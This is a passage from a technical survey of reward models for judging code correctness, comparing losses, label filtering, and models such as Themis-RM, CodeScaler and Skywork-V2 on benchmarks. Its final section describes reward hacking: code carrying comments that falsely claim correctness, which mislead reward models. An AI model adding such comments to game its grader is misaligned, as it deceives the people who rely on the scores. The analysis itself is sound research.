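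Afsharrad and colleagues criticise the margin loss for having no model of how people choose ratings, but their own formula partly supplies one. For the strongest rating, which has no upper threshold, the formula reduces to the margin loss with a learned margin, $-\log\sigma(d - \zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the highest threshold. The two methods differ on weak ratings, where the margin loss sets no upper limit on the gap $d$.

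*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) moves the grades from the pair to the single answer. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the chosen answer wins if a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t).$$

Training can also use a label of good, normal or bad for each answer, corresponding to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. In the simplest version, only combinations of ratings that fit both answers' labels count towards the probability. The final version allows more combinations, so that training still pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale.

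Suppose the model can't tell the two Go programs apart and gives both the same distribution, with 2% on a rating of 2, 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 28% on 8. Without quality labels, the probability of a win is 0.32 and the loss is 1.15. If a rater labels both programs good, the model can lower the loss just by separating them within the top three ratings. If tests label one good and the other bad, the labels raise the loss to 4.16 in the simplest version, even though the programs look alike to the model, and the loss stays high until the broken program's ratings move to the bottom of the scale.

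### Head-to-head results

In Meta's test, the margin helped modestly, mainly on pairs with clearly different answers, where a larger margin helped more. Without the margin, the Llama 2 helpfulness model agreed with 79.1% of "significantly better" labels but only 54.5% of "negligibly better" or unsure labels. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

Xie and colleagues compared several losses on the Unified-Feedback data, using the difference between the dataset's ratings as $m$. These are the RewardBench Reasoning accuracies, in per cent:

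| Loss | gemma-2b-it | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.41 | 71.70 |
| Strength inside the loss | 72.98 | 69.97 |
| Strength as a multiplier | 78.09 | 72.81 |
| Label smoothing | 72.28 | 72.52 |

The margin lowered Reasoning accuracy on both base models, the multiplier raised it on both, and smoothing had mixed effects. All these differences are smaller than the nearly 5 points by which single runs can differ by chance. The Llama baseline's published average also doesn't match its category scores. If its Reasoning score should be about 73.85, all three methods lowered Reasoning accuracy on Llama.

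Xie and colleagues suggest that the margin models overfitted to noisy ratings. Unified-Feedback combines several datasets, so a rating difference of 1 may not mean the same thing in each. A rater can also pick the better answer but misjudge how much better it is. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning preference strength, simulates such errors by shuffling strength values among training pairs. But the corrections in the earlier table suggest another cause that would apply even with perfect ratings, which is that the margin keeps training focused on strongly rated pairs the model has already learned.

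Xie and colleagues also combined each loss with NormBT, their method of weighting pairs by representation distance. On gemma, NormBT alone reached 80.71% accuracy on Reasoning, compared with 80.83% when combined with the multiplier, 80.96% with smoothing and 77.02% with the margin. Once close pairs had more weight, the multiplier and smoothing made no noticeable difference, but the margin still seemed to lower accuracy.

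Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran their comparison on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 6,766 training pairs. They trained one set of reward models directly and another set starting from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. RewardBench scores, in per cent:

| Starting point | Loss | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | Bradley-Terry | 80.3 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
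| Base model | Strength inside | 78.5 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Base model | Multiplier | 83.5 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Bradley-Terry | 82.9 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Strength inside | 83.8 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Multiplier | 85.7 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The multiplier had the best overall score whether training started from the base model or the helpfulness model, and much of its lead came from Chat Hard. On Reasoning, the plain loss was the best of the three from the base model and the worst from the helpfulness model. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so small differences in RewardBench scores are harder to trust. The results therefore support the multiplier for general preferences but don't establish how it affects mathematics and code.

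Their argument for the multiplier compares loss values. If the model ranks a "much better" pair correctly by only 1, the margin loss is 2.13, which they consider too high for a correct prediction, while the multiplied loss is 0.94. The gradients, which determine what the model learns, are closer together at 0.88 and 0.81. They differ more on serious mistakes. When the model misranks such a pair by 3, the gradient is 1.00 with the margin loss and 2.86 with the multiplied loss.

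Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, also tested losses designed to widen the score gap, and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently did better. They say public preference data is noisy, partly because the differences between answers are "overly subtle". Yet their collection includes OffsetBias, about 8,500 pairs whose rejected answers look well-formed but contain specific errors, so they didn't exclude subtle differences when the errors were deliberate.

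### Dropping pairs with small score gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue most explicitly for dropping pairs with weak preferences. They train a reward model on all the data, use it to score every training pair, and then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest absolute score gaps.

Their justification compares the loss from a single label with the loss averaged over many raters. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, the two losses differ by $(1 - p)d$. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the data and write the result as

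$$\left[\text{Var}(p) + (E[p] - 1)^2\right] \times E[d^2].$$

Lin and colleagues conclude from the first factor that the error is smallest when preferences are strong and consistent. But splitting the average into two factors requires $p$ and $d$ to vary independently, and they define $p$ as $\sigma(d)$. The squared error for one pair is then $d^2(1 - \sigma(d))^2$, which is 0 at $d = 0$, peaks at about 0.078 near $d = 1.3$, and falls to 0.020 at $d = 3$. Pairs with $d$ close to 0 contribute almost no error because either label gives them nearly the same loss.

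The gradient supports their conclusion better. A flipped label reverses the direction of the correction, and the variance this causes is $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer a given response. The variance is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.09 when nine in ten agree, so pairs without a clear favourite do produce the noisiest updates.

Lin and colleagues also found that a small gap is a good sign of a doubtful label in this dataset. They had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half, and its verdicts matched the original labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%, and its verdicts matched the labels less than 50% of the time.

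They then used the filtered reward models to train three language models with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with the chosen answers in the test set. Win rates in per cent, using the best proportion of data for each method:

| Language model | All data | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| open_llama_3b_v2 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40 |
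| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50 |

Filtering raised "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the chosen answer, by 5 to 11 points over the full dataset. Picking the best of several proportions inflates the results for both filtered and random subsets, but the filtered data also beat the random subsets by at least 6 points. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed, and wider score gaps can raise calibrated accuracy without improving the ranking.

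Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not test mathematics or code. Their filter would probably drop the Go pair. With score-layer weights of length 1, a pair at a representation distance of 0.2 has a score gap of at most 0.2, while the average gap in their full data was between 1.1 and 1.3. A filter on score gaps therefore removes near-identical pairs almost automatically, even when their labels are certain.

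### Results with graded labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested graded labels by relabelling the Skywork data with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They converted its score gaps into probabilities and used these to derive labels with two, three or five levels. The binary labels were sampled at random according to the probabilities, so a pair with a probability of 0.6 got the opposite label 40% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on binary labels scored 76.7% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for three levels and 81.0% for five. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 82.4% with binary labels and 85.8% with either three or five levels.

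These gains from graded labels were measured where weak preferences are noisy by construction, so we can't infer from them what happens when a weak preference hides a real error. If the 27-billion-parameter model misses a bug, it gives the pair a probability near 0.5, and the smaller model learns to score the two programs about equally. Human grades can have the same defect. If 55% of readers prefer the working program, a label of 0.55 accurately records their preferences but understates how much better that program is.

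The researchers also varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Going from no ties to 75% ties raised the Llama model's RewardBench score from 76.6% to 77.5% and lowered the Gemma model's from 83.2% to 82.4%. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties help, but on this benchmark the effect is small and inconsistent. Training on ties alone failed, as one would expect, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

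*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives separate results for mathematics and code. The table compares its method without and with quality labels, using MATH and MBPP+ from PPE. Accuracies in per cent:

| Qwen2.5 model | MATH | MBPP+ | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | 70.1 → 71.6 | 59.0 → 63.0 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| 14B | 70.7 → 74.0 | 67.4 → 67.0 | 89.3 → 87.3 |
| 32B | 73.2 → 76.8 | 66.2 → 67.2 | 91.3 → 88.9 |
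| 72B | 75.9 → 77.1 | 54.1 → 62.0 | 89.3 → 89.1 |

Quality labels improved seven of the eight results on mathematics and code but lowered every RewardBench score. An AI system assigned the quality labels, with simple manual corrections. The paper suggests that this worked for tasks with explicit correctness labels but introduced labeling errors elsewhere. On role-play data with quality labels, even the margin loss scored slightly higher overall than plain Bradley-Terry (64.2% against 63.5%). The reliability of the quality labels may matter more than the choice of loss.

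### When a small gap means difficulty

The findings conflict less if the meaning of a small gap between the reward model's scores depends on where the label came from. When tests determine the label, raters can't add noise by guessing, so a small gap mostly shows that the model hasn't learned the difference between the responses. A small gap on a pair that people labeled by guessing can instead mean that there was no difference to learn.

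Noise alone doesn't justify dropping a pair. Suppose raters pick the correct program in 60% of weak pairs. At a score gap of 0, a right label gives a gradient of 0.5 towards the correct program, and a wrong label gives an equal gradient the other way. The average is 0.1 in the right direction, a fifth of what a reliable label gives. Keeping these pairs at their ordinary weight preserves this signal, while boosting them also amplifies the noise. If a misleading cue lowers the raters' accuracy to 45%, the average gradient favours the broken program, and the developer should drop or relabel the pairs.

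Strength ratings could reflect correctness instead of resemblance under annotation rules like those for HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters must choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and may choose "slightly better" only if the answers are equally correct. Under these rules the Go pair should have a strength of 3, and the multiplier would raise its correction from 0.62 to 1.87. The multiplier and NormBT would then both give the pair extra weight.

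Whether to boost, keep or drop a pair with a weak preference depends on whether the raters find the bug. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues average the three most similar ratings for each pair, round the result, and drop the pair if it comes to 0. They also drop pairs whose three ratings span more than two points. Suppose one rater traces the loop and gives a 3 in favor of the correct program, while two others look only at the layout and give 1 and −1. The ratings span four points, so this rule drops the pair even though one rater was right.

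Removing pairs with widely spread ratings helped on their general-purpose data. When the researchers put those pairs back, the overall RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and Reasoning fell from 96.7% to 94.6%. They didn't publish a similar test for the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0. They defend the multiplier partly by saying that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, but they don't measure those mistakes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a related assumption in a simulation that flips labels more often when the strengths being compared are close.

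Lin and colleagues' GPT-4 check is the most direct published evidence of noise, but it covers only conversation. Quality labels improved results on mathematics and code but lowered them on RewardBench, which comes closest to separating the two cases. However, the labels also add information about each answer, so this result doesn't isolate the treatment of weak pairs. Xie and colleagues' comparison can't separate the cases either, because it mixes rated pairs from many sources in training and measures the result on planted bugs and mathematics together. None of these studies applied the same boost or filter separately to test-labelled and rater-labelled pairs with equally small score gaps.

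## Whether scalar models recover when training pairs test correctness

The four explanations predict different results when a scalar model is still trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but on pairs in which the chosen program works and the rejected one doesn't. If ordinary preference labels caused the failure, accuracy on code should recover. Most of the failure should remain if the model can't check a program in a single forward pass, if it learns too little from similar answers under this loss, or if it can't learn right and wrong from comparisons. Several teams have trained reward models on such pairs since 2025, but all of them changed something else too.

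### Themis-RM

In May 2026, Paul and colleagues released their benchmark along with Themis-RM, a family of scalar reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models are built on the Qwen3 language models and trained on about 354,000 pairs of code. The pairs cover the same eight programming languages and five qualities as the benchmark, and a prompt usually specifies which quality the model should judge.

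About 127,000 pairs come from GitHub, where the chosen answer is a file after a change and the rejected answer is the same file before it. For another 55,000, a language model inserted bugs into existing answers, with instructions to keep the code's structure and avoid names or comments that would reveal the bug. Programming contests supply faulty programs paired with their fixes, and programs that are slow or use too much memory paired with better ones. The rest are mostly security fixes and pairs from a code-search dataset, where the rejected program is a close but wrong match for the query.

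Commits come without a prompt or a label, so classifiers first picked out changes that seemed to fix a bug or improve one of the other qualities. Several language models then had to agree that each change had a single clear purpose, and a language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer. Nobody ran the code, so the "correct" version in these pairs is one that developers merged and did not revert, and that language models judged to be an improvement.

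Training has two stages. The model first makes two passes over 110,000 pairs of general preferences and code-search results, then one pass over the code pairs. Both stages add two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) - \lambda \log p(y_c \mid x) + \mu\,(r_c + r_r)^2.$$

The second term trains the network to keep predicting the text of the chosen answer, $y_c$, which limits how far its internal vectors drift from those of a working language model. The third is the penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which keeps them near zero. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward extreme scores and is presumably a mistake.)

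Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of this recipe removed. Accuracy on the benchmark's functional correctness pairs, in per cent:

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Functional correctness |
|---|---:|
| Full recipe | 91.75 |
| Without the added terms | 89.43 |
| Without the added terms or the first stage | 86.43 |
| Code pairs about correctness only | 90.31 |
| Code pairs about security only | 78.67 |
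| Code pairs about readability only | 76.56 |
| Code pairs about speed only | 74.91 |
| Code pairs about memory use only | 69.97 |

The last five rows come closest to the proposed experiment, because the base model and the loss stay the same and only the subject of the code pairs changes. The model trained on correctness pairs scored 12 to 20 points higher than the models trained on other subjects. Some of that gap may be due to the amount of data, since the sets probably also differ in size, but the model trained on correctness pairs alone scored only 1.4 points below the full recipe.

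The third row is less encouraging. Training on the full set of code pairs with the plain loss and no first stage gave 86.43%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which starts from the same Qwen3 model and also uses the plain loss, reached 87.25% with a far larger collection of mostly general preferences. So the code pairs alone did no better than good general data. The first stage added 3 points, which counts against the view that general preferences only distract a model from correctness. However, about 42,000 of the pairs in that stage came from the code-search dataset, and those may account for most of the gain.

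### Where the gain comes from

The functional correctness score combines six datasets. Accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Pairs | Skywork V2, 8B | Themis-RM, 8B | Themis-RM, 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEvalPack, planted bugs | 628 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| DebugEval, debugging exercises | 724 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| MDEval, bugs modelled on GitHub code | 134 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| RunBugRun, contest programs and repairs | 2,430 | 84.9 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
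| GitHub bug fixes | 825 | 77.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| Partly correct programs | 37 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 89.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Themis model ranked 215 more pairs correctly than the Skywork model. It gained 113 pairs on RunBugRun, 98 on the GitHub fixes and 9 on the partly correct programs, and lost 5 across the other three datasets, where both models rank nearly every pair correctly.

All three gains are on kinds of pairs that also appeared in the training data. Besides the commits, the training mix contained roughly 7,000 pairs from RunBugRun's training split and 2,896 pairs in which the rejected program passes most but not all of its tests. Familiarity with these kinds of pairs could explain much of the improvement.

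The doubt is greatest for the commits, because one procedure produced both the training and the test pairs. Paul and colleagues used separate repositories for the two sets, with training commits from before March 2019 and test commits from June 2019 onwards. This keeps the same change from appearing in both sets, but it doesn't remove patterns that the procedure creates in both. For example, a bug fix often adds a check or handles one more case, so a model could learn to prefer the version with the extra condition. The same kind of language-model panel also approved the pairs in both sets, so the reward model may have learned what such a panel accepts as a fix.

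Two safeguards against test data appearing in training are weaker than they look. The researchers removed any training pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test prompt, but a language model wrote the prompts for commits, so the check is a poor test for overlap in the code. The date split applies only to the reward model's training. Qwen3 appeared years after the last test commit, and its original training data may include the repaired files. This would help every reward model built on Qwen3, including Skywork's, so it can't by itself explain the 12-point difference between Skywork's model and the researchers'.

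An independent benchmark would give stronger evidence. Paul and colleagues filtered their data against RM-Bench but published no RM-Bench scores for Themis-RM. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM scored 70.0% overall and the Skywork model 67.9%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 350 pairs.

The partly correct programs are this benchmark's closest match to GPT-4o's natural errors, but there are only 37 of them. The smaller Themis model ranked 23 correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, while the largest ranked 33 correctly, which is clearly better than guessing.

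The 2024 results left open whether reward models weakly detect real errors or only react to how unusual planted bugs are. RunBugRun helps answer this by pairing a contestant's program that contains a real mistake with a repaired version, so the two programs have fewer unrelated differences. FsfairX, a scalar model from 2024, scored 77.1% on these pairs, compared with 54.1% when the correct and incorrect programs were independent samples from GPT-4o. This favours the view that reward models weakly detect real errors, although a human mistake may look more unusual to a language model than one of GPT-4o's.

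### Correctness pairs that helped less

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar models on about 300,000 pairs of Python programs labelled by tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing coding questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then wrote one solution per question, and the researchers deleted every test that this solution failed. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on that solution. If it mishandled an edge case, the researchers deleted the correct test for that case.

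Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question and paired them by the share of tests they passed. The chosen program had to pass more than 80%, the rejected one had to pass at least one test, and the gap had to exceed 40 percentage points. Under this rule, a program that passes 90% of its tests can be chosen but never rejected, so the model is never trained to score nearly correct code below correct code. They trained the model for one pass over the data with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

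On the Themis benchmark, the resulting AceCodeRM scored 82.48% on functional correctness with 7 billion parameters and 73.67% with 32 billion. The larger version scored only 43.2% on GitHub bug fixes, about four standard errors below guessing.

The order reverses on RM-Bench. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, ran both versions on it and averaged over all nine style comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% on code and the 32-billion-parameter model 72.1%, while the best code score among the leading models of 2024 was 59.4%. Training on pairs labelled by tests therefore seems to have worked for GPT-4o's natural errors. RM-Bench compares independent samples from one model, as do Zeng and colleagues' training pairs, whereas the Themis benchmark consists mostly of human code before and after a repair.

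Some of AceCodeRM's poor results may also come from how it was tested. In the Themis study, both versions scored below 24% on the original RewardBench, where random guessing would score 50%. But Zhu and colleagues measured 88% or more for both on RM-Bench's safety prompts. A model that judges refusals that well is unlikely to do so badly on RewardBench unless something went wrong with the prompt format or the scoring.

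InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model that InternLM trained on more than 2.4 million preference pairs, scores 79.30% on functional correctness. Another team tuned a version on 100,000 code pairs and published a score of 79.82%, but its results on the six datasets work out to 78.92%, as does its average over the whole benchmark. The published figure probably has two digits swapped, in which case tuning on code slightly lowered accuracy. Tuning raised accuracy on planted bugs from 94.6% to 96.7% but lowered it on contest repairs and GitHub fixes. Without knowing how the team made and labelled the code pairs, we can't tell whether they were a fair test of correctness data.

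### What the successful models had that the others lacked

Variety in the training pairs is one possible explanation, and Paul and colleagues tested part of it. They trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs from all eight languages and another on 50,000 pairs in Python alone. The mixed-language version averaged 85.3% across all five qualities, compared with 78.6% for the Python version. The Python version trailed by 14 points on C++ and led by less than one point on Python.

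The kind of comparison probably affects AceCodeRM's performance more than the programming language does. Its training data contained self-contained functions and no edits to larger files. The data was also all in Python, yet the 7-billion-parameter version trailed the Skywork model by 10 points on the benchmark's Python pairs and by only 5 on C++.

The base models differ too. Themis-RM and the Skywork model start from Qwen3, AceCodeRM from the older Qwen2.5-Coder, and the InternLM model from an even earlier generation. Regularisation accounts for at most a few points, since removing both added terms lowered Themis-RM's accuracy by 2.3 points. Strengthening it by raising $\mu$ to 0.1 or 0.5 also lowered accuracy.

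### CodeScaler

Zhu and colleagues built stricter pairs from programs that a Qwen3 model wrote while they trained it with reinforcement learning on 24,000 contest problems. Each problem had at least five tests, and its official solution passed all of them. Each of the 52,574 pairs matched a chosen program that passed every test with a rejected program that failed at least one. A reward model trained on a looser set, which also allowed chosen programs that passed more than 70% of their tests, was about half a point worse at selecting programs.

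They also added rejected answers that solve a different problem. Xu and colleagues had found that reward models for mathematics often ignored whether a solution matched its question, so these answers help test whether a scalar model can learn to take the match into account. On held-out data containing mismatched code, the probability that a correct solution outscored a wrong or mismatched one rose from 0.911 to 0.990.

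CodeScaler starts from the Skywork V2 models and continues training with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. These are RM-Bench accuracies in per cent, before and after that extra training:

| Size | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.7 billion | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 |
| 4 billion | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 |
| 8 billion | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 |

Training on code alone improved scores on mathematics more than on code at every model size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement in general, but part of the improvement comes from relying less on style. Across all tasks, the smallest model gained 7.0 points on hard comparisons and 0.9 on those with equal style, but lost 1.1 on easy ones. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.8, 2.4 and 0.7 points respectively, so it also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

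The same training barely helped on the Themis benchmark. CodeScaler-8B ranked 8 more of the 4,778 correctness pairs correctly than the model it started from. It gained 18 on contest repairs but lost 13 on GitHub fixes. As with AceCodeRM, the training helped on the test that resembled the training pairs.

The bias toward length also remained. The program CodeScaler scored highest for each problem was on average 28% longer when it was wrong than when it was right. In one problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps that move all black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters, with a comment on each step, scored 7.53. The wrong program scans the string from the wrong end, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls left. For two balls already in the correct order, white then black, it returns 1 instead of 0.

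### Skywork-Reward-V2

The models that CodeScaler builds on had already overcome much of the earlier weakness in judging reasoning and code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how Skywork narrowed a pool of 40 million preference pairs to 26 million in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels under a written protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. To judge whether code was correct, they had a language model run it. The team then trained a reward model, looked for verified pairs that it misjudged, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each verified pair, they retrieved up to 8 others if the probability $p$ that the model gave to the right answer was at most 0.5, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, otherwise. A pair ranked correctly with $p = 0.6$ still led to four retrievals, and one with $p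 = 0.9$ led to one. Language models labelled the new pairs, given similar human-checked examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

Another way to act on a pair with a small score gap is to collect more pairs like it and label them carefully. The team did this instead of giving the pair more weight.

The second stage processes the remaining millions of pairs without human annotators. It keeps a pair's existing label when the first-stage reward model confidently agrees with it, and uses language models to relabel doubtful pairs. A wrong label can therefore survive if the reward model confidently makes the same mistake.

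The new Skywork reward models were trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss. An earlier Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.5% on the correctness part of PPE and 64.7% on RM-Bench. A new one, built on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 72.1% and 81.1%. The new data more than made up for the smaller model, which largely rules out the base model as the cause of the improvement. Most of that data isn't specifically about correctness, so the result supports using better and broader data rather than correctness labels in particular.

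### What the explanations predicted

If the loss gives too little weight to near-identical pairs, models trained with plain Bradley-Terry should be bad at detecting planted bugs, especially small models. The smallest Skywork V2 model has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the gemma model that Xie and colleagues used, yet it ranks 94.0% of the HumanEvalPack pairs correctly. Qwen3 may have memorised some of those solutions, but the result is still evidence against the claim that the loss prevents such learning. It does not test the weaker claim that models learn slowly from near-identical pairs. Nobody has yet trained a model with NormBT on data like these to see whether it reaches the same accuracy from fewer pairs.

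If the labels are the problem, scalar models should recover when training pairs test correctness, and the Themis runs on separate qualities fit that prediction well. But under the plain loss, a broad general collection did as well as code pairs, which this explanation would not lead us to expect. CodeScaler's length bias also shows that labeling pairs with tests doesn't remove a misleading cue.

The strong form of the one-pass view is wrong. A scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters now scores 13 points higher on RM-Bench code than the best model of 2024, which had 340 billion, and the best Skywork V2 model scores higher still. The gap between mathematics and code, which we would expect if this view were right, has shrunk from 6 points in the 2024 Skywork model to between 1 and 2 in its 8-billion-parameter successor. A weaker form may still be true, in which one pass is enough for familiar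 kinds of error but not for programs that are nearly right. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found written reasoning most useful on such programs, and 37 test pairs are too few to show how well scalar models judge them.

AceCodeRM, CodeScaler and the Skywork models learned from comparisons alone, so a model can evidently learn from them to rank right answers above wrong ones. But comparisons don't establish a threshold score between right and wrong answers, so when Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler's scores for reinforcement learning, they had to convert the scores to positive numbers and assign 0 to code that didn't parse.

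## Whether pairwise accuracy predicts results in selection and training

Most of the evidence so far is about how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly. Developers also need it to pick a correct answer out of many, or to train another model to write correct answers more often. Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can give very different results in both uses.

### One correct answer among ten

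Suppose a language model writes ten solutions to each problem, exactly one of them correct, and the reward model scores the correct one above a wrong one in 90% of comparisons. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scored solution, so it fails if even one wrong solution outscores the correct one, even when the reward model scores the other eight lower.

How often this happens depends on where the 10% of errors fall:

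| Where the errors fall | Best-of-ten picks the correct solution |
|---|---:|
| On 10% of problems, the correct solution scores below all nine wrong ones | 90% |
| Scores of correct and wrong solutions follow two overlapping bell curves | 61% |
| Each comparison goes wrong independently of the others | 39% |
| On 90% of problems, one wrong solution scores above the correct one | 10% |

If errors were independent, the figure would be $0.9^9$, or about 39%. A scalar model's errors can't be fully independent, because the correct solution has one score, which is used in all nine comparisons. If that score is too low, the solution loses several comparisons at once. The bell-curve calculation accounts for this, so 61% is more realistic when the model has no systematic errors.

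A systematic bias pushes the result towards 10%. If the reward model gives higher scores to long programs with many comments, one such program among the nine wrong ones is enough to cause a wrong selection. CodeScaler made this kind of error when it gave the long, wrong program for the black and white balls problem a higher score than the correct one.

Sampling more candidates also gives the reward model more chances to score a wrong solution highest. With 99 wrong solutions instead of nine, the bell curves give a success rate of 26%, although pairwise accuracy is still 90%. The task gets easier when several candidates are correct, because choosing any of them counts as a success.

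### Re-ranking forty programs

Paul and colleagues tested selection directly. For each of a set of contest problems, they collected 40 programs in each of C++, Java and Python, written by several open language models, and ran them all on tests. Each reward model then ranked the 40 programs. To measure how well a model retrieved completely correct programs in its top ten, they used Hits@10, which normally means the share of problems with at least one correct program among those ten. They also correlated the ranking of all 40 programs with the test results.

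The table puts these results, averaged over the three languages, beside pairwise accuracy on the functional correctness part of their benchmark.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy, % | Hits@10, % | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 74.5 | 0.27 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 27.3 | 0.02 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 95.3 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 91.1 | 0.38 |
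| WorldPM-72B-RLHFLow | 86.0 | 43.0 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 78.5 | 79.3 | 0.10 |

The first five models differ by at most 3 points in pairwise accuracy but by up to 68 points on Hits@10. Athene-RM-70B's Hits@10 scores were between 25% and 29% in the three languages, while CodeScaler-8B's were between 95% and 96%. The smallest Skywork model was 9 points less accurate than Athene on pairs but did far better at finding correct programs.

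Athene's 27% is at most slightly better than chance. The largest Themis model reached about 98%, so nearly every problem must have at least one correct program among its 40. If exactly one is correct, ten programs drawn at random include it 25% of the time. If two are correct, the ten include at least one of them 44% of the time, so Athene did worse than chance if problems typically have several correct programs.

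The kind of pair probably explains much of the contrast. More than half of the correctness pairs are RunBugRun's contest programs and their repairs. Athene scores nearly the same as CodeScaler on those (85.0% and 85.6%), so unfamiliarity with contest problems can't explain Athene's weaker results. The two programs in a repair pair share most of their code and were usually written in one style, so a reward model's preference for a certain style has little effect on the comparison. That preference has a large effect on a list of programs by several language models, where it can put one model's wrong programs above another's correct ones. Ranking each language model's programs separately would test this explanation.

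Some of the low scores may be due to prompt formatting or scoring, as may AceCodeRM's implausibly low RewardBench scores. AceCodeRM-32B got 22.3% on Hits@10 in Python, below what guessing should give, but its rank correlation there was 0.34. Athene-RM-8B got about 35%, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 91% with a similar correlation. Rankings that follow the test results that well should put more correct programs in the top ten. Athene-RM-70B's Hits@10 score is consistent with its correlation, which is close to zero.

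CodeScaler scores only about 4 points higher than the Skywork model of the same size that it started from, even though its extra training used the same kind of material as this test.

### Code that makes claims about itself

In reinforcement learning, the answers that a reward model scores change in response to its earlier scores. If it scores answers higher for including a comment that the code is correct, the model being trained can learn to write that comment.

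Venkatkrishna and colleagues built a test for this weakness in *Aletheia*, published in January 2026. They tried twelve ways of altering a program and kept the six that misled language-model judges most. Three make a wrong program look better by stating that it is correct, that an experienced developer wrote it, or that it is the reference solution from the contest's website. The other three make a correct program look worse by stating that it is incorrect, attributing it to a junior developer, or adding comments about errors it doesn't contain.

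The six modifications were chosen by counting how often a judge that changed its verdict switched to the wrong program. Renaming variables and compressing the code had little effect in either direction, with 56% and 51% of changed verdicts going to the wrong program. The most damaging modification was a note calling the correct program incorrect. It sent 60% of changed verdicts to the wrong program for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 86% for a 32-billion-parameter judge, so a larger judge isn't necessarily harder to mislead.

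Paul and colleagues ran scalar reward models on pairs from this test, where guessing gives 50%. On average across three languages, Athene-RM-70B ranked 53% of pairs correctly, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model 57%, Nemotron 61%, CodeScaler-8B 73% and the largest Themis model 82%.

The comparison between Skywork and CodeScaler is the most informative because it shows the effect of CodeScaler's extra training on correctness pairs. That training barely changed its accuracy on the Themis correctness pairs but raised its score on altered code by 16 points. Training on correctness pairs may therefore help more than pairwise accuracy on ordinary code suggests. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from resistance to misleading text, because CodeScaler may simply be better at judging these programs, and Paul and colleagues give no scores for the same pairs without the alterations.

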